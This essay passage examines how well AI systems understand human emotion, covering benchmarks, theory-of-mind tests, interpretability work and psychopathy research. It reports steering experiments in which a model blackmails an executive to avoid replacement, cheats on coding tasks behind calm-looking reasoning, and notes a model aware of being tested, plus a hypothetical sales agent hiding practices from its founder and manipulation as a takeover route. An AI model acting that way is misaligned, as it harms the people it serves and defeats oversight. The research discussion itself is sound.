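Longer memory would help a system learn how a particular person behaves. If the student often smiles when she is embarrassed, the probability of a smile under distress might be 0.7 for her instead of 0.2. Her smile after the exam would then raise the probability of joy from 10% to only 11%.

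Even a little personal information about someone changes the emotions people expect them to feel. Houlihan and colleagues gave observers a photograph and a short description of each player. When a player chose to split the pot and the other player stole it, observers expected more envy from a software engineer than from a city councilman. The program partly reproduced such adjustments, with a correlation of 0.47, but observers often disagreed about them and were relying on stereotypes. A system that remembered years of conversations with the engineer could instead rely on how he had actually reacted to being cheated.

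A superintelligence could also choose questions that help it work out what a person feels. A customer who hesitates over a washing machine may be worried about leaks, money or whether it will fit through her door. Asking "What happened with your last one?" might reveal which it is faster than studying her face would.

### What more intelligence could not supply

Intelligence cannot make up for facts that a system has no way to observe. If the student smiles at everyone regardless of how she feels, her smile is equally likely whether she is joyful or distressed. Seeing it therefore leaves the probability of joy at 10%, however intelligent the system is.

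Suppose two customers look, speak and behave identically in a shop. One is anxious about leaks, and the other had a call from a hospital that morning and hasn't mentioned it. A system that knows only what happened in the shop must give the same answer for both. A very intelligent one would recognise that it could not tell them apart and would estimate how likely each explanation was. To do better, it would need the second customer's phone records, or she would have to trust it enough to tell it about the call. People can decide whether to share such information, although a system that was good at persuasion might influence that decision.

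Mixed feelings pose another difficulty, because the smile calculation assumed that the student felt either joy or distress, and she might feel both. *On the Enjoyment of Sad Music* cites a review of 63 studies, which concluded that mixed emotions are real and measurable. *Eliciting mixed emotions* describes the opposing view, that someone who seems to have mixed feelings is happy about one thing and sad about another. In *Lay conceptions of “being moved”*, researchers classified 64% of the accounts of joyfully moving experiences as mixed, including one from a woman whose pregnant daughter had almost died.

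A system could handle much of this by estimating each feeling separately, as the observers in the wheel experiments did on eight scales. But if the student's state has no exact mix of joy and distress, no observer can discover one.

People can be wrong about their own feelings, so asking someone how she feels is not a sure way to check a guess about her emotions. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that we lack privileged access to our mental states and partly infer them from our behaviour and circumstances, much as we infer other people's. In one theory they describe, a person notices that she feels good or bad and that her heart is racing, considers the situation, and chooses a label. Before a first date, she could label the same feeling "excited" or "terrified".

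A system trained to match such labels would learn the mistakes in them. A system that disagreed with a label might be right, but that would be hard to prove. *Naïve Theories of Emotions* found that people expect others to be uncertain or conflicted about their own feelings when the emotion is unpleasant, mixed or at odds with social norms, as relief at a funeral might be. A skilled reader of emotion would be especially valuable in these same cases.

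A machine might sometimes understand a person better than she understands herself, as a close friend can. If a customer insists that she isn't worried about leaks, a system could infer that she is and predict that she will return to the subject before she pays. Checking whether she does would test the prediction directly but the inference about her feelings only indirectly, though someone selling warranties may need only the prediction.

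## What tests of emotional understanding show

In most tests of emotional understanding in AI, a language model reads a short story about a fictional character and chooses the feeling that character most likely has. It scores a point for matching the answer key. Models now often outscore the average person. How much that proves depends on where the answer key came from, since there is no real person who can confirm what the character felt.

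### Tests designed for people

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on five tests that psychologists had written for humans. Each model took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

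| What the test asks | Source of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action would help someone in distress most | Experts' judgement | 52% | 78% |
| Which emotion someone feels, or what caused it | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| Which two emotions fit a longer description | Cues that theory and earlier studies link to each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| Which thoughts would help after a setback at work | A classification of coping strategies | 56% | 86% |
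| How to treat an upset colleague or client | A theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models led by 18 points on the two tests that ask what someone feels, and by 26 to 30 points on the three that ask what to do about it. The larger lead on those three may be because advice on handling disappointment and conflict is very common in written text.

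All six models scored more than one standard deviation above the human average, and two of them scored more than two above it. If human scores follow a bell curve, roughly one person in 44 would still do better than a model two standard deviations above the average. The people tested were students, university staff and online workers, but a superintelligence would have to beat the best therapists and negotiators.

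Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five tests, including the answer keys. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT's, but the results varied widely between tests. ChatGPT's version of the first test in the table was too easy, with an average score of 93%. On the third test, people averaged only 47% on ChatGPT's version, compared with 68% on the original. ChatGPT's version may have been harder, or its answer key may have been wrong in places.

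Models had done worse on a test written specifically for them. *EmoBench* (2024) consists of 400 handwritten multiple-choice questions, some about what people feel and some about what to do, such as how to answer a late-night text from a friend who has just been through a break-up. The best model scored considerably lower than the average person. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) later tested several models on the same questions, and all of them scored below 65%. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

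A test's scoring can also favour a machine. One test of emotional awareness asks test-takers to describe in writing how the people in a scene would feel. Richer descriptions earn more points, so a fluent writer has an advantage. ChatGPT-4 scored 97 on this test, while French men average about 56 and French women about 59, according to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, found that models did well on tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy.

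### Feelings that people hide

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified apparent and hidden emotions. Apparent emotions are easier to read, as when a customer says "I'm terribly worried about leaks." The models answered 480 questions written by experts, in both English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of apparent emotions but only 32% of hidden ones. The best score on hidden emotions was Gemini's 38%.

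In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature but suggests no improvements. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that he felt aggrieved, while the answer key gave aversion or dissatisfaction. The experts may well be right that the reply expresses resistance rather than hurt, but a real person could easily feel both.

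The difference between languages raises a similar doubt. GPT-5 scored 58% on hidden emotions in Chinese, 26 points higher than in English, even though translating a story doesn't change what its characters feel. The models may have missed cues in the English version, or the answer key may fit Chinese conventions for expressing displeasure better than English ones.

Models that are better at recognising feelings are not always better at responding to them. Lv and colleagues ranked nine models by comparing their replies in pairs, and GPT-5 came eighth in English conversation and last in Chinese. Kimi K2 came first in English, although it answered fewer recognition questions correctly than GPT-5. In one conversation, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model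 Doubao put into words the hurt she had only implied. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

### The transparent bag

Psychologists have published many theory-of-mind tests, which are probably in the training data of language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model could therefore pass by relying on memorized wording. One way to check is to change a detail in the test so that the right answer is reversed.

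In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to standard theory-of-mind tests, soon after another researcher had concluded that models performed about as well as nine-year-olds. In one standard story, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that the person would believe it held chocolate.

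In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story one step at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. The mistake may therefore have had little to do with beliefs, since a model with that gap could reason correctly about what follows from a false belief and still misjudge who has one.

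In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison of 1,907 people and three models. They wrote new questions with the same logic as the published ones, in case the models had memorised those, and GPT-4 did about as well on the new questions. It matched people on false beliefs, where nearly everyone got full marks, and beat them on irony, hints and stories about misleading or indirect speech.

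GPT-4 did worse than people only on questions about social blunders. In one story, Lisa calls a friend's curtains horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 correctly identified the remark as hurtful, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right, so its earlier mistakes came from too much caution about committing to an answer.

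LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, got nearly full marks on the questions about blunders and outscored people. But the correct answer to the key question was always that the speaker did not know, so a model that tended to assume ignorance would score very well without understanding the blunders. Further tests suggested that this tendency explained LLaMA2's score.

Strachan and colleagues also tested altered stories like Ullman's. The GPT models again did badly, but so did the 757 people tested, who failed on half of the stories. Failing after a small change therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks theory of mind, unless we conclude the same about people.

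Newer models are much harder to mislead. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found large improvements since 2023. It attributes most of the gain to models becoming more capable overall, and some to the reasoning that many now write out before answering, which makes them less sensitive to wording.

Models still sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked, however. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in autumn 2026 on questions that are easy for people. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or had accepted a false premise. Wrong answers made up about 9% of all attempts, so these errors occurred in fewer than one attempt in 100. The rate on altered puzzles alone must be higher, because many questions tested other tasks, such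 as counting objects in a picture.

### Faces and voices

Someone reading a story learns from the text that a customer frowned, but a salesperson has to notice the frown and work out what it means. Interpreting expressions is less reliable than most people assume. In a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary greatly between cultures, situations and individuals. The same facial movements can also accompany several different emotions, or none.

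Barrett estimates that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. A program that treated every scowl as anger would miss most angry people and misjudge some who were only concentrating. More computing power would not fix this, because the face often doesn't show what the person is feeling. The program would need to know what had happened to the person, as an observer does when using Bayes' rule to infer emotion from a smile.

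Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 article for the claim that software already recognises emotion in video, audio and text about as accurately as people do. Matching human accuracy is a modest achievement if people often misread faces. The result may also depend on how accuracy is measured, since researchers commonly use actors' intended emotions or viewers' opinions as the right answers for such recordings.

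*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests general-purpose models that can take in more than text. It covers basic emotion recognition, emotions that develop over a conversation, and socially complex cases.

Current models have trouble with pictures of any kind. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers on their exam to visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. The visual questions were the easiest for people and the hardest for the models.

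The exam had no category for faces or feelings, so it doesn't show that models misread expressions. But a model that misjudges directions could have trouble following someone's gaze, and the customer in the washing-machine shop gave herself away partly by looking at the price tag. Thinking for longer may not help much. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased the share of mathematical and symbolic question sets that the model answered correctly every time from 55% to 98%, but the share of visual sets only from 67% to 70%.

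The exam used text and images, so it doesn't show whether a model can recognize emotion in a voice. A model that reads only a transcript can't detect that the speaker's voice is shaking.

### Who decides the right answer

Suppose researchers film 100 customers who each ask the same question twice, and show the films to a large audience. Most viewers say that the customer is impatient in every film. Later, 70 customers report that they were impatient and 30 that they were worried. One observer always gives the majority's answer, while another correctly identifies how every customer felt.

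| | Score if viewers set the key | Score if customers set the key |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer who agrees with the majority** | 100% | 70% |
| **Observer who is always right** | 70% | 100% |

A test scored by consensus would rank these two observers in the wrong order, because it would count the better observer's 30 extra insights as mistakes. No score on such a test can demonstrate superhuman insight, since full marks show only perfect agreement with the majority. Training on the same answer key would compound the problem by rewarding a model for giving up its better guesses.

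In *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) assessed models' understanding of emotion using over 500 adults as the reference. This is a sensible test of whether a model understands emotions as people ordinarily do, but it cannot identify a model that understands them better than those adults do.

If a panel of psychologists sets a test's answers and is right about some cases that most people misjudge, a model can beat the average person by agreeing with the panel, but it can't beat the panel. This limit partly applies to the 81% that models averaged in the study by Schlegel and colleagues, because experts decided which actions were best on one of the five tests.

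The other answer keys came mainly from theories. Appraisal theory supplied the answers to questions like the one about Alfonso, so a high score on them shows that a model's answers fit the theory, which is useful to know if the theory is right. But Gandhi and colleagues found that some of the theory's predictions often differ from people's answers. Where they differ, a test-taker's score depends on which of the two the designers used as the key.

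The six models in the study by Schlegel and colleagues gave very similar answers, with an agreement score of 0.88 where 1 would be perfect. This doesn't show that the answers were right, because the models may have agreed only because they had learned the same conventions from much the same text.

Answer keys based on consensus are still useful for detecting poor emotional understanding. Someone who thinks Alfonso feels regret has probably misunderstood the story or the word. Emotion words also get their meaning from how people use them, so understanding "relief" partly means knowing what most people would call relief. When the character is invented, there may be no fact about the character's feelings beyond the consensus. But a high score isn't evidence that a machine can detect what humans miss.

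### Asking the person

In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes developed a method for testing how accurately people infer what someone else is thinking and feeling. Researchers film two people talking. One of them, the target, then watches the recording and writes down what he or she was thinking and feeling at particular moments. An observer watches the same recording and guesses what the target thought and felt at those moments. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* explains that the standard for judging the guesses has to come from the target, more or less by necessity, because thoughts and feelings are subjective.

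Psychologists call the result empathic accuracy. According to *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, some now prefer "inferential accuracy" because the skill doesn't always make people kinder. A poker player, for example, can use it to win money from an opponent.

Judges compare each guess with the target's report and give 2 points if the content is essentially the same, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. Over ten moments, an observer who gets one right, comes close on two others and misses the rest scores 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. Men scored about this well when guessing their partners' thoughts in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*. People can score this low even with someone they live with, so a machine has plenty of room to do better.

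The method also suits language models in one respect, because, as one paper's title says, *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, and these models are best at handling words. But Schlegel, Strachan, Lv and their colleagues all tested models on written scenarios, so their results do not show how well a model's answers would match a real person's report.

A test of superhuman ability would need several things that existing tests lack. It would have to use real people who privately recorded their feelings soon after having them, before anyone guessed what they were. If they heard the machine's guess first, a persuasive machine could raise its score by talking them into agreeing. The recordings would also have to be new, so that no model could have been trained on them, and come from more than one culture.

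The machine would also need strong opponents with the same information. These should include experienced therapists, the target's close friends and, to meet the standard Genewein and colleagues set, large teams that pool their guesses. If only the machine had years of the target's messages, a win might reflect better records rather than better judgement.

The most informative cases would be those in which human observers agree on what a person feels but that person says they are wrong. A superhuman reader of emotion would get many of these right while still outperforming people on the other cases. Giving unusual answers would not be enough, because most are mistakes. Asking for probabilities would help distinguish insight from lucky guesses. If a machine assigns an 80% probability to its answer in each of 100 cases, about 80 of those answers should be right.

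The target's report is still an imperfect standard, because a machine that understood her feelings better than she did would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with her. Researchers could reduce this problem by also having each observer predict something the target does later, such as whether a customer who denies being worried goes home and looks up the guarantee. If the machine disagreed with her report but predicted her behaviour better than the report did, that would be some evidence that the machine was right about her feelings.

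### Emotion concepts inside a model

Examining a model's internal activity gives evidence that does not depend on an answer key for each story. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the patterns of activity for different emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, have similar patterns. The main difference among the patterns corresponds to how pleasant an emotion is (a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings), and another corresponds to its intensity (0.66). This suggests that the model has learned how people relate emotions to one another, but not that it understands emotions better than people do.

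The model also uses different patterns for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. It needs this kind of distinction to answer an angry customer calmly. Sofroniew and colleagues describe related work on theory of mind by Zhu and colleagues, who found they could tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a character's belief as true or false. Changing that activity changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks, so the model was apparently using it.

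In a similar intervention, called steering, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened an emotion pattern while the model worked and recorded what it did. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant at a company. It learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one was too aware of being tested to attempt blackmail.

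| Change to the model's activity | Share of trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% |

Strengthening an emotion didn't always push behaviour further in the same direction. A slight increase in "angry" made blackmail more common, but a large increase led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage.

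Steering also changed how the model treated people. One user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now afraid to paint. The unmodified model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. Strengthening "loving" made the model encourage the belief and call the paintings a gift, while weakening "loving" made it reject the idea more bluntly.

These experiments show that the patterns influence what the model does, but not that it reads people accurately, because the researchers didn't measure its judgement of what the executive or the painter felt. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns' effects "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply subjective experience.

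They also may not show in what the model writes. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" pattern and about 70% when they strongly boosted it. In one example with the pattern boosted, the model's written reasoning was calm and methodical as it worked out how to cheat, with no clear sign of desperation.

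## Understanding emotion without feeling it or caring about it

People who hear that language models outscore the average person on tests of emotional understanding may object that a machine without feelings can't really understand emotions. This assumes that understanding an emotion requires having emotions. Others may be reassured because they assume that a machine that understood our suffering so well would care enough to want to prevent it.

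### How people read each other

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have argued about how people work out what others think and feel. According to simulation theory, we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and use our own reactions to predict theirs. A chess player imagines being on the other side of the board, decides what she would play, and expects her opponent to play it. According to theory-theory, we instead apply a body of knowledge about how minds work, most of which we could not put into words. That knowledge might include the rule that people who want something usually do what they believe will get it.

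The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the difference with an aeroplane. You can predict how it will behave in certain weather by calculating from its specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or by building a model and testing it. When we simulate other people, we don't have to build a model because our own mind serves as one.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman divides the process into three stages. In the washing-machine shop, the salesperson first imagines the customer's flooded kitchen and comes to feel something like her anxiety. He then recognises his own state as anxiety, and finally attributes it to her. On this account, a salesperson who could not feel anxiety would have no such state of his own to recognise.

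Some of the best evidence for simulation comes from disgust. The encyclopedia describes a brain-scanning study in which the same region was active when people smelled foul odours and when they watched disgusted faces. Huntington's disease damages this system, among others. People who have it struggle both to feel disgust and to recognise it in faces, although they can still see faces properly and know what disgust is. Simulation theory also explains why people so often assume that others know what they know. Someone who uses his own mind as a model of another person's has to set aside his own knowledge, which takes effort.

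But people with Huntington's disease can still recognise disgust from visual clues other than faces, so even humans have another way to recognise it. People also can't work out the mental effects of an unfamiliar drug by imagining they've taken it; they have to know what the drug does. Most researchers now think people combine simulation with theory, though they can't yet say how much each contributes.

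### A mind unlike ours

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that simulating another person's mind depends on a theory of how minds work. If he imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagined would depend on what he knew about bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Goldman and Jane Heal replied that a person can use her own mind as a model of someone else's because the two are similar enough, but she can't use it as a model of a bridge.

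Their reply works for people, but it implies that a machine with a mind very unlike ours would have to rely on theory. This would be a serious handicap for a machine that knew little about us, but might not be for one that knew a great deal. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical "Super-Reasoner" called Rosanna, who pictures a yellow banana without using her visual system, by working out what the image would be like from her detailed knowledge of vision. A superintelligence might work out what grief is like in the same way, without feeling it.

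Rules about feelings have exceptions, so simulation theorists have good reason to object to relying on them. Jimmy is usually happy when he finds a dollar, but perhaps not if he has just seen his friend drop it. Imagining ourselves in Jimmy's place alerts us to exceptions that we would never think to write down. A program that works from a short list of rules would miss many of these, but language models learn from an enormous number of stories, which contain many of the exceptions.

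Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, suggest that fairy tales, novels and film scripts amount to large training sets for theory of mind. The plot of Little Red Riding Hood, for example, depends on her not knowing that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place. They leave open whether simulation theory or theory-theory describes what the models do. Simulation seems to require a body and an emotional life, but a model writing as a character does something similar when it produces what a person in that position would probably say. Models also need vastly more language than a child before they show any theory of mind, so similar test scores don't mean that the two reason the same way.

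### The embodiment objection

Some critics think that a system without a body could never understand emotion properly. Children learn about other minds partly by playing pretend and paying attention to things together with adults, as well as through language. Our bodies also respond to other people's feelings. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* describes how our facial muscles copy the expressions we see, and reports that people who do this more tend to be more empathic.

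One version of the objection is that bodies supply information that text leaves out. This is plausible and testable. Language models have made mistakes about what people can see inside transparent bags, and *Understanding Large Language Models* attributes many of these errors to the fact that the models learned about the world only through language. A model might similarly miss something about nausea or exhaustion that anyone with a body knows. But video, sound and heart-rate measurements could supply some of the missing information. An obstetrician who has never given birth can still learn to judge how much pain a patient is in.

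A system that had never felt fear would not know what fear is like, so in one sense it would not understand fear, however well it predicted the behaviour of frightened people. A bereaved person may want to be understood in this sense, by someone who knows what grief is like. But to exploit a customer's fear, a salesperson needs to know only what causes it, how it shows and what it will make the customer do.

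The models that outscored people at judging the feelings of fictional characters had no human body, so that much skill does not require one. It is harder to show that it doesn't require feelings, since nobody can prove that the models have none. However, most people who object that understanding emotion requires feeling it are sure that the models feel nothing. If they are right, a system without feelings can already match or beat the average person at judging feelings in written stories. If the models do have feelings, the objection doesn't apply to them.

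Feeling emotions might still help at the highest levels of skill, or in reading faces, where evidence from Huntington's disease suggests that it helps people. If so, a machine without feelings might find some tasks harder, but it would not necessarily fail at all of them.

### Why intelligence does not fix a goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like perpendicular axes on a graph. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI would have a reason to learn what frightens the islanders, since they might get in its way, but its goal would give it no reason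 to care whether it frightened them.

There are minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis gets some support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. On his view, believing that a customer is anxious leads a salesperson to reassure her only if he wants something that reassuring her would achieve. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have a desire strong enough to override them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could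 exist, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, which seeks whatever its reward signal measures, whether that is human happiness or the number of grains of sand counted.

All this concerns what is possible. It does not show that a superintelligence is likely to have a strange goal or, as Bostrom adds, that it would be easy to give one a goal we like.

People who worry about this often imagine a genie that knows exactly what you meant by your wish but doesn't care. Telling the system to do what people really mean is difficult because developers have to set its goals before it is intelligent enough to understand such an instruction fully, and their own understanding is imperfect. Once the system does understand what they meant, it will act on that knowledge only if doing what they meant is already one of its goals.

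Suppose a company trains an AI sales agent by rewarding it for every warranty it sells. As the agent becomes more capable, it may work out that the company's founder would be ashamed to see it frightening customers whose machines are already covered. This knowledge would help the agent predict what the founder will do, and perhaps hide the practice from her, but it would not by itself change what training had taught the agent to pursue.

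### The evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and a tendency to manipulate people. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) describes a common theory that psychopathic people have normal cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy. That would explain how they can charm and manipulate others without sharing their distress.

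Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, tested this in 227 students and members of the public. Participants looked at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations, chose which of four words described each person's state, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly they empathised. Those with more psychopathic traits gave lower ratings but were not significantly worse at choosing the right word or at recognising emotions in moving faces. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* reports a similar pattern in prisoners, with almost no correlation (0.09) between psychopathy and scores on a test of reading feelings from people's eyes.

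Either kind of empathy can be weaker without the other. *Dissecting empathy* found that psychopathic traits were associated with a weaker emotional response to others but not with poorer perspective-taking, while autistic traits were associated with poorer perspective-taking but not with a weaker emotional response.

Other evidence is less clear. Burghart and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found deficits in both kinds of empathy, with only a slightly larger one in affective empathy. Their own study links psychopathic traits to difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, which partly accounted for the lower empathy. Simulation theory would predict this, but all their measures were questionnaires. Utanğaç and Lander report that questionnaire scores explain only about 1% of the variation in people's performance on tests of cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is even harder to check,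 because participants also rated themselves in the photograph test.

Psychopathy also has several components. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* links the interpersonal and emotional traits to less concern for others, and the antisocial lifestyle traits to less perspective-taking. An average over everyone with a high psychopathy score may therefore hide people who understand others well but don't care about them.

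Psychopathic people may be able to share feelings. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes an experiment in which adults with psychopathy watched clips of someone's hand being hurt. When they simply watched, their brain activity had little overlap with their response to their own pain. When the researchers asked them to imagine what the person felt, the overlap was similar to that in other people. Brain activity does not prove feeling, but *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most earlier studies had recorded only spontaneous reactions. Those studies could show that psychopathic people did not respond normally, but not that they were unable to.

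Language models have a loosely similar gap between what they can do and what they do unprompted. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models that correctly answer questions about someone's beliefs often fail to use the same information when they act, unless a prompt tells them to consider those beliefs first. A sales model might identify a customer as worried when asked, but not take this into account when quoting her a price.

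One person who understands others well but doesn't care about them is enough to show that understanding doesn't guarantee caring. This is true even if most psychopathic people have mild deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy. But we can't infer from this how often understanding would occur without caring in machines, whose goals come from training and not from a human upbringing.

Sharing a feeling is also different from caring about the person who has it. Someone may find a friend's distress so upsetting that he leaves the room, while a tired nurse may look after a patient conscientiously without sharing her pain. An AI might therefore treat people well without feeling anything, as long as their welfare was among its goals.

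### Reasons to expect caring

Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Some of them also think that anyone who fully grasps these facts will be moved to act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that needless suffering is bad, much as it would discover a theorem, and so try to prevent such suffering.

Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. He compares it to a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still arrange his agonising Tuesday very efficiently. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom also relies on the possibility of final goals so stable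 and overwhelming that nothing else would displace them.

This answer depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence also included general wisdom, and a moral realist could reasonably say that wisdom involves responding to moral reasons. On that reading, a machine indifferent to suffering would not be superintelligent, but it could still plan better than everyone and would be just as dangerous. The realist's argument is reassuring only if no system could become that good at planning without also becoming moral. This is hard to believe because some clever people are cruel, although they are not superintelligent.

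A more practical reason for hope is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people comforting each other, apologising and arguing about what is right. Developers then reward considerate answers. Bostrom accepted that an AI copied directly from a human brain might inherit human motives, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Training on human writing is much less direct, but it may still pass on some human motives. In 2012 he thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That contrast looks less sharp today, because models learn to imitate a wide range of human concerns before developers train them for any particular job.

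But human writing includes many swindlers and flatterers too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the view that a language model plays characters, so the same model can play one that claims to be conscious and another that denies it. It can presumably also play a kind shop assistant or a callous one, depending on its later training and instructions. Warmth doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since strengthening the "loving" pattern inside Claude made it encourage a frightened user's superstition. Human writing gives a model the materials for concern, but developers still have to get it to act on that concern reliably, even when doing so would lose a sale.

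### Could a machine feel?

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on what a system computes, not on what it is made of. They believe a patient would stay conscious even if surgeons replaced all of the patient's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that did the same job. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2023 assessment in which Patrick Butlin and others took functionalism as a working hypothesis and judged AI systems by criteria drawn from the leading scientific theories of consciousness. Butlin's group found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met many of the criteria.

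Later research has made the comparison closer in one respect. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in language models, a set of a few dozen active concepts that a model can report and use for many purposes. When they disabled it, the model could still parse and classify text, but its flexible reasoning got worse. They took no position on whether the model has experiences.

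Biological naturalists would not expect such a discovery to settle the question. Anil Seth, who defended this view in 2025, thinks consciousness is closely tied to being a living body that has to keep itself alive. If he is right, a computer could reason perfectly about fear without feeling any, because it has nothing at stake. The dispute is mostly about what consciousness requires, so learning more about how language models work may not resolve it.

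Asking models whether they feel emotion doesn't help much. Prompts designed to cause anxiety raise their scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxation prompts partly lower them again, but a model could produce this pattern just by having learned how anxious people answer. Even a conscious machine might not have emotions, because emotions would require experiences that feel good or bad (sentience), and a machine's experiences might be neither.

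Researchers judge how well a machine reads or steers people by its results, so they can assess these abilities without knowing whether it feels anything. If feelings improved its performance, the results would include that improvement. Whether the machine has feelings could still matter enormously for how we ought to treat it.

A machine's influence may depend more on whether people believe it has feelings than on whether it does. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which most of a representative sample of Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and those who used it more often tended to attribute more. A customer may find it harder to turn down the warranty if they think doing so will hurt the sales agent's feelings.

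## From understanding people to influencing them: the experiments

An AI could influence people through their emotions without having feelings itself. In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed the "superpowers" that would most help an AI take control of the world. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, one of them is social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and get people to serve its goals. An AI without social skills might still acquire them if it was good enough at AI research to build them for itself.

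In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman said he expected AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. Bostrom's claim is about a machine that does not exist yet, but researchers can already test Altman's forecast by comparing current models with human persuaders.

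### What influence requires

A salesperson who notices that a customer is anxious still has to predict what would change her decision. To do that, he needs a causal model of how her beliefs affect what she does. He also needs access to her, which he loses when she walks out, and she has to trust him enough to take him seriously. If the effect of one conversation fades, he may need to repeat it.

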